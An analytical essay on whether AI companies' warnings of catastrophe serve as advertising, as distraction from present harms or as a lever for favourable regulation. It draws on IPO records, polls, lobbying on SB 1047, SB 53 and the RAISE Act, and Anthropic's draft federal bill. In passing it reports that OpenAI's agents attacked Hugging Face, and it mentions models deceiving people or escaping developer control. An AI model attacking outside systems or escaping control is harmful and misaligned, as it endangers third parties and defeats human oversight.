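Molly White's tracker puts AI super PACs' spending on House and Senate races alone at $79 million, well below the roughly $117 million implied by the two networks' own figures. The larger sum may include state races and general advocacy. Neither total is enormous by the standards of 2026. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Musk alone spent more than $445 million, though AI was only one of his many interests. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, report that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mostly to help Republicans. Not all of that should be counted as money against AI regulation.

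ExxonMobil's grants to groups that disputed climate science or opposed climate action came to about $2 million a year, much less than even Public First's figure. But the AI money mostly goes to elections, which cost far more than the think tanks ExxonMobil funded. The fair comparison would be with the oil industry's campaign spending, which has been far larger than its spending on doubt.

The side that wanted more regulation outspent the side that wanted less in the Bores race and, by the networks' own figures, in the midterms as a whole. Philanthropists have also spent far more on studying AI catastrophe than anyone is known to have spent on disputing it. The oil companies' opponents were rarely so well funded. But these totals leave out the AI companies' ordinary lobbying and advertising, in which they tell officials and customers every day that AI is useful and safe to buy.

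## Whether the warnings work as advertising

### Why danger might sell AI but not petrol

AI companies assure customers that their product is safe to buy, while their chief executives warn that it could kill everyone. According to the hype reading, the two messages work together because a machine that could wipe out humanity must be extraordinarily capable, and therefore very valuable to businesses. The warnings would then make investors want shares in the company, engineers want to work there, and customers want the product before their competitors have it.

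Warnings about climate change don't advertise petrol, because the carbon dioxide that warms the planet is a waste product and does nothing to move the car. If scientists discovered that petrol warmed the planet twice as much as they had thought, drivers wouldn't pay more for it. As AI executives describe it, the danger of an AI model comes from the same abilities that customers pay for. A model that finds security flaws can help a bank fix them or help a thief exploit them.

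In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport overlooks this difference. To show how absurd AI companies sound, he imagines Ford publishing a glossy report saying that its F-150 pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it can't do anything about this while less cautious car makers exist. But Ford's report would ruin its sales, because catching fire has nothing to do with what makes a truck useful. AI companies' warnings would also be terrible advertising if AI were like a truck in this way.

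Even for AI, a warning of extinction works best as advertising on an investor who believes that AI is powerful but not that it could kill everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investor thinks an AI company will be worth $2 trillion if the technology transforms the economy and $200 billion if it doesn't, and gives the transformation a 30% chance. The company is worth $740 billion to him. After hearing an extinction warning, he decides that AI is more powerful than he thought and raises the chance to 40%. If he ignores the part about extinction, the company is now worth $920 billion to him. If he also believes that a quarter of those transformations would kill everyone, its value falls to $720 billion, slightly less than before the warning. Real investors may well ignore the part about extinction, since a fund manager can't do much to prevent it and wouldn't be blamed for ignoring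 it.

### Who alleges a plan

Critics call AI companies' warnings of catastrophe "criti-hype", a word Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech introduced in 2021. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel was mostly complaining about academics and journalists who believed companies' boasts and turned them into warnings. Companies now issue such warnings themselves, and the people who accuse them of hype disagree about whether it is deliberate.

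Richard Seymour, who wrote the Jacobin article, doesn't doubt the good faith of Coxon or of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. But he thinks their fear works as hype because it makes the companies' work look supremely important and in need of enormous investment. He also thinks the fear rests on a confusion. In his view, a language model has goals only as a thermostat does, but researchers describe its regular behaviour as a goal and then treat that description as something inside the machine that could make it deceive people or seize resources. This is a fair warning about loose language, but a system doesn't need an inner life to do damage. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, whether or not what they were pursuing should be called a goal.

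Serazio also claims only that the warnings have the effect of advertising. He thinks the pitch has become more frenzied as the economics of AI have grown more precarious. The investments pay off only if people use AI in every part of their lives, and he argues that people will do that only if it seems astonishingly good. His argument is more convincing about investors than about customers, because someone who wants help with an everyday task, such as running a book club, has little reason to care whether the software could also overthrow a government.

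Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, alleges that the advertising is intentional. Speaking in New Delhi in October 2026, he called extinction warnings "an effective tactic to convince investors that maybe your technology is really powerful", according to NDTV Profit (2026). He thought companies also wanted publicity and protection from free competing models. His evidence is that companies have these incentives. They do, but Ng has incentives too, because he sells AI courses and invests in AI start-ups. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, was more careful, telling the BBC that some of the alarm could be marketing ahead of the companies' stock-market debuts.

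Newport leaves open whether the companies believe their warnings, which he calls "doom trolling", but thinks the warnings are indefensible either way. He argues that if the companies believe them, they should stop building AI at once and try to stop everyone else, and if they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. Only the second charge is an accusation of hype. Newport may be right that the companies are behaving badly, but that wouldn't show that the warnings bring in customers.

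Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, gave a more mixed explanation in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026): fundraising, justifying the companies' existence, audience engagement and perhaps a little ego. This is probably closer to how people behave, but it is almost impossible to test because it allows for every motive at once.

### Fundraising and the stock market

The warnings didn't scare investors away from Anthropic. The company went public in November 2026, two months after Amodei urged the industry to slow down. It priced its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised more than $107 billion, including private placements, in the largest initial public offering (IPO) in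 history. Its seven founders also sold more than 23 million of their own shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price.

This timing made people suspicious. Two months before the listing, the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the companies were presenting themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

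Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value suggest what they cared about. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers thought in early October that the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. They cut this to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances later that month, and to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. The estimate was highest soon after the September warnings, as the hype reading would predict, but both cuts followed financial news.

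Investors also had more ordinary reasons to buy Anthropic's shares. The company reported $16.3 billion of revenue for the first half of 2026, up 1,300% from a year earlier, and its programming tool, Claude Code, drove much of the growth. One analyst quoted in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) thought some buyers feared missing out on a rare chance. A research firm expected index funds, which buy whatever is in the index they track, to buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) mentions doomsday warnings alongside mounting debt as causes of unease.

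Anthropic even put the warning in the document it wrote to sell its shares. Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) describes a draft prospectus in which the company warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and notes that few companies, if any, had ever told investors this. The draft had about 80 pages on risks and 48 on the business. The version Anthropic filed in October had 93 pages on risks, compared with 38 in the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI.

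The risk disclosures in Anthropic's IPO filing are poor evidence of a sales pitch. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, who studies listings at the University of Florida, as saying that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. American law requires them to, and shareholders can sue over a risk that a company left out. A company that expected to gain from warning of catastrophe would also have little reason to bury the warning among cyberattacks and staff turnover. The founders' letter to investors is stronger evidence. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes them as writing that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". That sentence links danger with power, as the hype reading describes, and the founders addressed it to people deciding whether to buy shares, though it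 could also just be what they think.

If executives used fear to raise money, they should sound most frightened when they need it and calmer afterwards. Their record is mixed:

| Date | What executives said | Money raised around that time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman and Amodei sign the extinction statement | Anthropic had announced a $450 million round a week earlier |
| September 2024 | Altman publishes *The Intelligence Age*, which doesn't mention extinction | OpenAI closes a $6.6 billion round nine days later |
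| October 2024 | Amodei publishes *Machines of Loving Grace*, on how good AI could be | Amazon puts another $4 billion into Anthropic the next month |
| January 2026 | Amodei warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* that real danger is closer | Anthropic raises $30 billion in February |
| September 2026 | Amodei and Altman call for slower development | Anthropic prepares to list its shares, and OpenAI seeks private money |
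| 30 November 2026 | Both companies propose limits on their own technology | Anthropic had listed eleven days earlier |

Two warnings in 2026 came before large sales of shares, which a critic could cite as evidence that they served as advertising. But both executives also raised billions shortly after their most optimistic essays, and Amodei published his most detailed proposal for restraint after the listing had raised its money. Anthropic has raised money every year since its founding, so almost anything Amodei says will fall close to a funding round.

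Better evidence may come from Anthropic's share price. Now that the company is public, researchers can compare how its shares move just after a warning with how the wider market moves. Amodei's essay of 30 November was the first warning such a study could cover, and one essay is too few to draw a conclusion from.

OpenAI, by contrast, has put off its listing, apparently to its own disadvantage. On 12 September Altman told Fortune that 2026 would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public because the company had to work on safety and alignment. He added that it was unacceptable to take something like a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) presents the delay as being for safety.

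The delay was less of a sacrifice than it sounds. Business Today's *Sam Altman rules out OpenAI IPO as AI safety fears mount* (2026) reports that in June, when OpenAI had just filed its prospectus confidentially and SpaceX's shares had dropped sharply, the company was already considering waiting until 2027. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, though she left open an earlier date. She also said that the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). Altman may well have been worried about safety in September, but his company had more or less chosen the date before he gave safety as the reason. OpenAI remains private and could list in 2027.

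### What the companies advertise

Companies decide exactly what goes into a paid advertisement. If fear sold AI, one of them would presumably have tried it there.

Serazio studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and found themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Advertisers invite viewers to let AI organise a book club, write a child's fan letter or handle a eulogy. He argues that a technology with "artificial" in its name has to seem acceptably authentic before people will use it for such things. Zhu, Yao and Lupetti (2026), in *Unveiling Hype Patterns in AI Advertising*, also describe a market built on promises of efficiency and creativity.

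Super Bowl advertisements are among the most expensive in the world, and AI companies have used them to look friendly. OpenAI's "You Can Just Build Things" showed hands sketching and crafting, and teams solving problems. Wisconsin School of Business' *The Real Super Bowl Showdown* describes Google's advertisement, in which a family used the company's Gemini model to comfort a child about to move house. Anthropic, whose chief executive gives the most detailed warnings, used its spot to make fun of advertisements inside chatbots.

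Serazio counts both the reassuring commercials and the frightening warnings as parts of one sales pitch. But if nearly opposite messages both count as salesmanship, nothing a company says could prove the theory wrong. A narrower version avoids this problem by holding that the commercials are for customers and the warnings are for investors and officials. An extinction warning also gets free news coverage. This version fits the evidence better, but it means accepting that the companies don't expect ordinary customers to find extinction attractive.

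### What the warnings cost

Americans were wary of AI before the latest warnings. In a November 2025 poll for the public relations firm Edelman, 32% said they were confident about AI and 17% wanted to see more of it in everyday life (Weigel, 2025, *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*). Serazio, citing a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, calls AI deeply unpopular. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, reports that after Coxon's resignation the pollster David Shor found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. He also cites a national poll in which nearly eight in ten wanted to slow or stop AI development.

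It is hard to say how much of the dislike comes from the warnings. According to Pew, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The extinction statement came out during those months, but so did the first wave of news about ChatGPT. In Shor's poll, more voters expected widespread job losses (80%) than a threat to humanity. Dislike also does not necessarily reduce sales, since Anthropic's revenue multiplied while polls were bad for the industry.

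The warnings have more clearly hurt AI companies politically. In October 2026 Axios reported that members of Congress and White House advisers were tired of hearing AI executives predict the apocalypse. NDTV's *AI कंपनियों से अमेरिका परेशान, व्हाइट हाउस ने भेजा 'साइलेंट मैसेज'* reported that even those who supported the industry wanted its leaders to build their products quietly and safely, as other industries do. Senator John Curtis, a Republican, thought it would be hard to find an industry more out of touch with ordinary Americans. Another Republican senator, Bernie Moreno, wrote to Amodei to complain that his comments caused panic. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, said that nobody should trust billionaires with decisions about public safety.

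Some regulators suspected a strategy when Anthropic and OpenAI began releasing bad news on Friday nights and publishing essays at the weekend. Officials wondered whether the companies were trying to improve their reputations before going public or whether inexperienced staff didn't understand Washington. The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), which also relayed the Axios story, says politicians thought the executives were adding to public anger by alternating between predictions of prosperity and apocalypse. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a hoax designed to help China.

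The companies also lose staff over it. Coxon left Anthropic, and Robert O'Callahan left Google, where his team worked on faster and cheaper AI chips, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Fear may also attract staff, since some engineers join a laboratory to make its models safer. Mowshowitz says that companies, especially Anthropic, discourage current employees from discussing extinction, mainly through social pressure, and he argues that a company using fear as marketing would want them to talk. His argument is sensible, though most companies like to control what their staff say even when they approve of the message. But Hubinger gave his 10% estimate in public and kept his job, and Seymour assumes that Anthropic approved.

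Scott Alexander gave a broader reply on Astral Codex Ten in October 2026. He calls the hype, distraction and capture stories "clearly false" and says such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". He points out that some of the leaders held these fears before they had companies, and that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more.

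The complaints from Washington support Alexander's last point, and Anthropic's prospectus lists a public backlash and stricter regulation among the risks to its business. An adviser planning a campaign would be unlikely to choose a message that angers voters and senators in both parties. But companies sometimes adopt foolish strategies, and this one didn't prevent the largest listing in history, so calling the strategy dumb doesn't show that companies aren't using it.

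Alexander has a good answer to Ng, who alleges that the warnings are a tactic. His reply is much weaker against Serazio and Seymour, who allege only that the warnings work as advertising, because a sincere warning can do that too. The worried academics show that people can believe in the danger without a financial motive, but not whether hearing about it makes a fund manager keener to invest.

### Whether they distract from present harms

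Many critics of the AI industry share Kayser-Bril's claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) explains their argument that money and attention are limited, so whatever goes to a hypothetical catastrophe can't help people whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a job or a loan. The critics say that regulators, academics and funders have all let extinction "hijack" the conversation. Some borrow the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with the suffering of the present.

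Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press in September 2026 that people were once again talking about existential risk while giving less priority to present dangers, and that armies already use AI systems to kill. She thinks existential risk suits Silicon Valley because it is a more comfortable subject than data centres, mass surveillance or war. Karl Bode, a technology journalist, puts more of the blame on the press in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026). He complains that a week of frantic coverage after Coxon resigned hardly mentioned corruption or deregulation, and that America's public-interest regulators no longer function. He dismisses the fear itself as the work of people without the credentials to judge, though that is hard to say of Hinton or Bengio.

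The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its possible benefits, and then said how much various risks concerned them. If the distraction claim were right, people who read about catastrophe should have become less concerned about immediate harms.

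The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their worries about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The sample was large enough that the experiments would probably have detected a sizeable effect if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms.

But survey experiments can't show what happens to a legislator's agenda. Survey respondents can be very worried about every risk at once, while a Senate committee can hold only so many hearings and its staff can draft only so many bills. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, whereas a politician may hear the same warning from executives, lobbyists and journalists for months. To find out whether the warnings distracted politicians, researchers would need to count the hearings, bills and staff time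 devoted to each kind of harm before and after the warnings began.

Events in 2026 give some hints. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), most of the backlash until September was about jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres, and then Coxon's resignation alarmed politicians in both parties within two days. Mowshowitz relays an account by Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares had arranged to meet one representative in Washington, but about six came to ask him what to do and how much time they had. Meeting Soares left them less time for issues like deepfakes, so the critics are right that attention can move quickly.

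But it didn't move far or completely. Sanger and Volz's *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* found almost no substantive response from the government in mid-September. Shor's polling put AI only 22nd out of 39 issues in importance to voters, even after its sharpest rise. If executives hoped that talk of extinction would distract voters from their electricity bills, it failed, since anger about data centres was still strong enough in November to hurt candidates, including the senator who lost in South Carolina.

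Attention to one danger may also help with another. Bristow and colleagues point out that people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction support many of the same policies. A rule that lets outsiders test a model before release could catch discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities, if the law requires tests for both. But legislators could write a law that covers only catastrophes, and a company facing lawsuits over present harms might prefer such a law.

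## Whether the warnings win favourable regulation

### How a rule can help the firms it binds

An AI company might also welcome a law on catastrophes because it would hurt competitors more than the company itself. The theory behind this suspicion dates back at least to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works "primarily for its benefit". One of the most valuable things the state can do for companies, and that they can't do for themselves, is keep out new competitors. When Stigler wrote, the board that regulated American airlines had not let in a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also explained that oil companies preferred limits on imported oil to a cash subsidy because new refiners would have entered the industry to share the subsidy.

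The import limits cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 each. Hardly anyone lobbies over $25, but a few oil companies with billions at stake will hire lobbyists. Stigler took this point about small groups from the economist Mancur Olson, as ProMarket (2021) explains. People now treat Stigler's article as the source of the idea of "regulatory capture", though he didn't use the phrase in it, according to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. A later critique in ProMarket says he overclaimed. Large firms don't always win even in his own data, where the smallest oil refiners got import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest got 3.8%.

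Safety rules can drive out competitors even when they apply equally to every company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law costs every AI developer $50 million a year. One large company sells $10 billion of AI a year and can easily pay. Five small companies each sell $200 million a year and make a profit of $30 million. The law would turn that profit into a $20 million loss, so all five close. Their customers now have $1 billion a year to spend elsewhere. If the large company wins $600 million of this and keeps 20% as profit, it gains $120 million. After paying the $50 million compliance cost, it makes $70 million a year more than it did before the law.

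A rule can help large firms by imposing costs that smaller rivals bear less easily. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and it can happen even when the rule does some good. Conversable Economist (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's examples, including American drug approval and the banking reforms of 2010. Many small banks closed after those reforms.

An exemption for small companies changes the result. If the law in the example applied only to developers with sales above $500 million, the five small companies would survive and the large one would be $50 million poorer. Several of the AI laws and bills below contain such an exemption.

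Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), observed that businesses often want regulation that helps them rather than less regulation. His title refers to bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans because they thought it wrong to drink on the Sabbath, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for the day. Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, adds that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to get a ban without the Baptists' moral case. Yandle also wrote, in a passage quoted by Cafe Hayek (2025), that a well-made regulation can serve an industry while citizens believe it serves only them.

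Marc Andreessen applied this story to AI in 2023. He cast people who sincerely fear the technology as the Baptists, and executives who would profit from a government-approved cartel as the bootleggers. The story doesn't show that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol, and it fits AI awkwardly because someone like Amodei would have to be both. But it explains why academics' sincere support for a law doesn't settle whether the law also enriches somebody.

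### Two companies that backed rules on their own product

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The industry disputed this for more than a decade. DuPont promised in a 1975 advertisement to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, but it largely gave up looking for substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it supported international limits, which governments agreed the next year in the Montreal Protocol. Yet on 4 March 1988 its chief executive told three senators that the science didn't justify dramatic cuts. Twenty days later, after a scientific panel had reported that the ozone layer was thinning, DuPont announced that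 it would phase out CFCs.

DuPont had something to gain from a ban on CFCs. CFCs were a cheap commodity that many firms could make, while the substitutes were expensive and needed a lot of research. No one would pay more for a substitute while CFCs were legal. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont saw the ban as a way to create a more profitable market. A treaty also protected DuPont from an American law that would have bound it but not its foreign competitors. Other historians put more weight on the science and the threat of national rules, and DuPont's substitutes were still years from the market in 1986.

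The public benefited too. A United Nations assessment published in 2023 expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. (Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down as well.)

Philip Morris sold about half of America's cigarettes when Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in 2009. The company had supported regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for years and had negotiated over the bill with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, so it fits the role of bootlegger and the campaign that of Baptist. Its main competitors opposed the law, and opponents called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The law limited advertising, which makes it harder for smaller brands to take customers from a famous one, and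 required FDA review of new tobacco products before sale. It also stopped the FDA from banning cigarettes or cutting their nicotine to zero. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone (2005) found in the company's internal documents that it wanted regulation partly to look respectable and to improve its position in lawsuits.

The law still did some good. It banned cigarettes with fruit or sweet flavours, and misleading words such as "light". Charles Courtemanche and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the flavour ban made teenagers about 17% less likely to smoke cigarettes, though some switched to cigars or to menthol cigarettes, which Congress had exempted. Years of lawsuits delayed the graphic warnings the law required.

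A company may profit from a rule that also protects people, so the profit doesn't show that the danger is invented. CFCs did damage the ozone layer, and cigarettes do kill smokers. Both companies asked for rules only after long doubting or denying the harm, whereas Altman and Musk warned about AI before they founded OpenAI. AI companies also have no harmless substitute to sell, unless a carefully tested model counts as a substitute for a careless competitor's, which is how Anthropic, at least, would like customers to see its models.

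### Licences in Washington and lobbying in Brussels

If AI companies warn of extinction to obtain favourable rules, we would expect them to ask for rules that their competitors would find harder to meet, and to support those rules once legislators have drafted them. A general request for regulation is weak evidence, since ExxonMobil supported a carbon tax for years without having to pay one.

Altman made the request that fits the theory best. In May 2023 he asked senators to create an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Microsoft also proposed licences for the most capable models that month. Stigler described this sort of control over entry, and OpenAI, which then had the best-known product, was well placed to get a licence. Altman told the senators that the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source projects,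 and OpenAI wrote the following week that weaker models should be exempt from licences and audits. Such limits would have protected most start-ups, but not those trying to catch up with OpenAI.

Altman later dropped his licensing proposal. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies could release powerful models. If OpenAI had wanted licensing in order to exclude rivals, it had no obvious reason to give up so quickly, since it had more rivals in 2025 than in 2023. But Washington had become more hostile to regulation, and Altman may have seen no point in antagonising those in power.

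OpenAI was already asking for less regulation in Europe. In September 2022 it sent European officials a white paper arguing that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk systems under the AI Act merely because someone could use them for a risky purpose. Billy Perrigo revealed this in *Time* in June 2023, a month after Altman's testimony. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) treats the white paper as an example of how regulatory capture can begin, because officials rely on outside experts and some of those experts work for the companies. The argument was reasonable, since the same language model can write poems and job rejections. Accepting it would also have saved OpenAI money, because the heaviest duties would have fallen on the businesses that used its models.

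The most blatant request for an exemption in Brussels came from Mistral, a French start-up that makes open-weight models. It lobbied, with help from the former French minister for digital affairs Cédric O, for a provision that would have excused it from the Act's requirements. Two of the experts interviewed by Wei, Ezell and colleagues for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy* (2024) independently brought up his case. The final law exempts open-source models from some duties unless they are powerful enough to pose “systemic risk”.

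In 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code that companies could follow to show they complied with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The companies whose leaders warned of extinction therefore accepted more oversight than Meta, whose leaders didn't. But most of those companies were already doing much of what the code required.

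### The state laws

California's Senate Bill 1047 tested how the companies would respond to a bill with real penalties. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. They could have been sued if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed. The bill was milder than what Altman had requested because it did not require developers to get a licence.

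OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in August 2024 that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that Congress should deal with the subject instead. Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, pointed out that it applied to any company doing business in California, so leaving the state would not exempt a company. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "Now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it."

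Anthropic first asked for changes to SB 1047, California's AI safety bill. It wanted the state to punish companies after a disaster instead of enforcing safety standards before one, and it objected to creating a new agency. Legislators accepted some of these changes, and Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. His support was useful, but it came after Anthropic had helped weaken the bill. Musk also supported the bill, though he said it was a tough call. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

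The bill would have been a poor tool for keeping out small firms, because they don't spend $100 million on training one model. OpenAI had little to gain from the bill and would have taken on some liability, so its opposition is what one would expect of any company that wants to avoid costs. That opposition does not support the theory that OpenAI warned of extinction in order to get strict rules.

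The next bill, Senate Bill 53, was less demanding. It required large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protected employees who raised concerns. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025 on the grounds that advances in AI "won’t wait for consensus in Washington" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*). OpenAI did not endorse it, and had asked Newsom the previous month to let companies meet California's requirements by following European or federal arrangements. Newsom signed the bill, whose main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

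Anthropic already published a safety policy, so the law required little change from it. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to meet the same standard. Amodei had made almost the same point publicly in a June 2025 article, described in CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all adopted such policies, but that companies might lose their incentive to disclose risks as models became more powerful. A law of this kind would also stop Anthropic from quietly dropping its own policy. The law does benefit Anthropic, but it disadvantages large companies that do less about safety, which is presumably what the public would want.

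New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. When the legislature passed it in June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that it was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, answered that it didn't apply to smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that reduced the fines and brought the bill closer to California's law, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the version she signed in December. The super PAC that Brockman helped to fund still spent millions against Bores.

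*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest American proposals failed and more moderate ones became law. Companies helped bring this about, though others also found SB 1047 too strict. In 2026 California and Illinois went beyond disclosure and passed laws on outside audits, which gave the companies more reason to want a single national law to replace the states' rules.

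| Company | What it or its leaders said | What it did about actual rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked for licences in 2023, called prior approval "disastrous" in 2025, and called for mandatory national rules in September 2026 | Sought lighter treatment under the EU's AI Act and opposed SB 1047. Did not endorse SB 53. Welcomed the final RAISE Act. |
| Anthropic | Asked for a national transparency standard in 2025 and for tests and speed limits in November 2026 | Sought changes to SB 1047, then gave it cautious support. Endorsed SB 53. Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws, but drafted a federal bill that would override some of them. |
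| Google | Pichai wrote in 2020 that AI was "too important not to" regulate | Opposed SB 1047. Signed the European code. |
| Meta | Its leaders mostly dismissed extinction and defended open-weight models | Opposed SB 1047. Refused to sign the European code. |
| xAI | Musk asked for oversight from 2014 | Musk supported SB 1047. Signed only the safety chapter of the European code. |

Of the five companies, Anthropic has most consistently supported binding rules, and Meta has most consistently opposed them. OpenAI's lobbying differs most from its statements.

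### National rules and Anthropic's draft

Amodei opposed a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws in 2025 because it would have left the country with no rules. OpenAI had asked the White House that March for relief from state laws, in return for companies voluntarily sharing their models with the government. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a compromise, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call (2026) reports that it would set federal rules and suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet for the safety of frontier AI, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override state laws.

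OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September 2026. In October, Politico revealed that Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill in Congress. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

The draft would make developers test their most powerful models, publish the findings, maintain strong security and let in independent evaluators. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies could pay them if the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, but no other agency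 could suspend a model.

The judge could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Zeteo responded that Anthropic thinks a model should be "permitted to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people". This is unfair, because the threshold governs when the state may stop a model in advance, and a company whose model killed 49 people could still face ordinary lawsuits. Anthropic didn't invent the numbers either. CSIS finds similar ones, 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion, in all the current American bills, and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that the draft borrows language from SB 53.

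But SB 53 uses its threshold to determine which risks a company must examine, while the draft uses it to limit when the government can intervene. Mother Jones objects that fraud and other common harms would not qualify. The word "imminent" may be a bigger problem for anyone worried about extinction. In September, Amodei warned of a swarm of AI agents six to twelve months away, and a company's lawyers could easily persuade a judge that such a danger was not imminent.

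The restriction on other agencies would also help Anthropic. In June the government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports. Under the draft, officials would have had to convince a judge first. Judicial review is a sensible protection against officials who might use safety as an excuse to punish a company they dislike, and Anthropic has had reason to worry about that. Even so, this part of the bill looks most like something a lobbyist would request.

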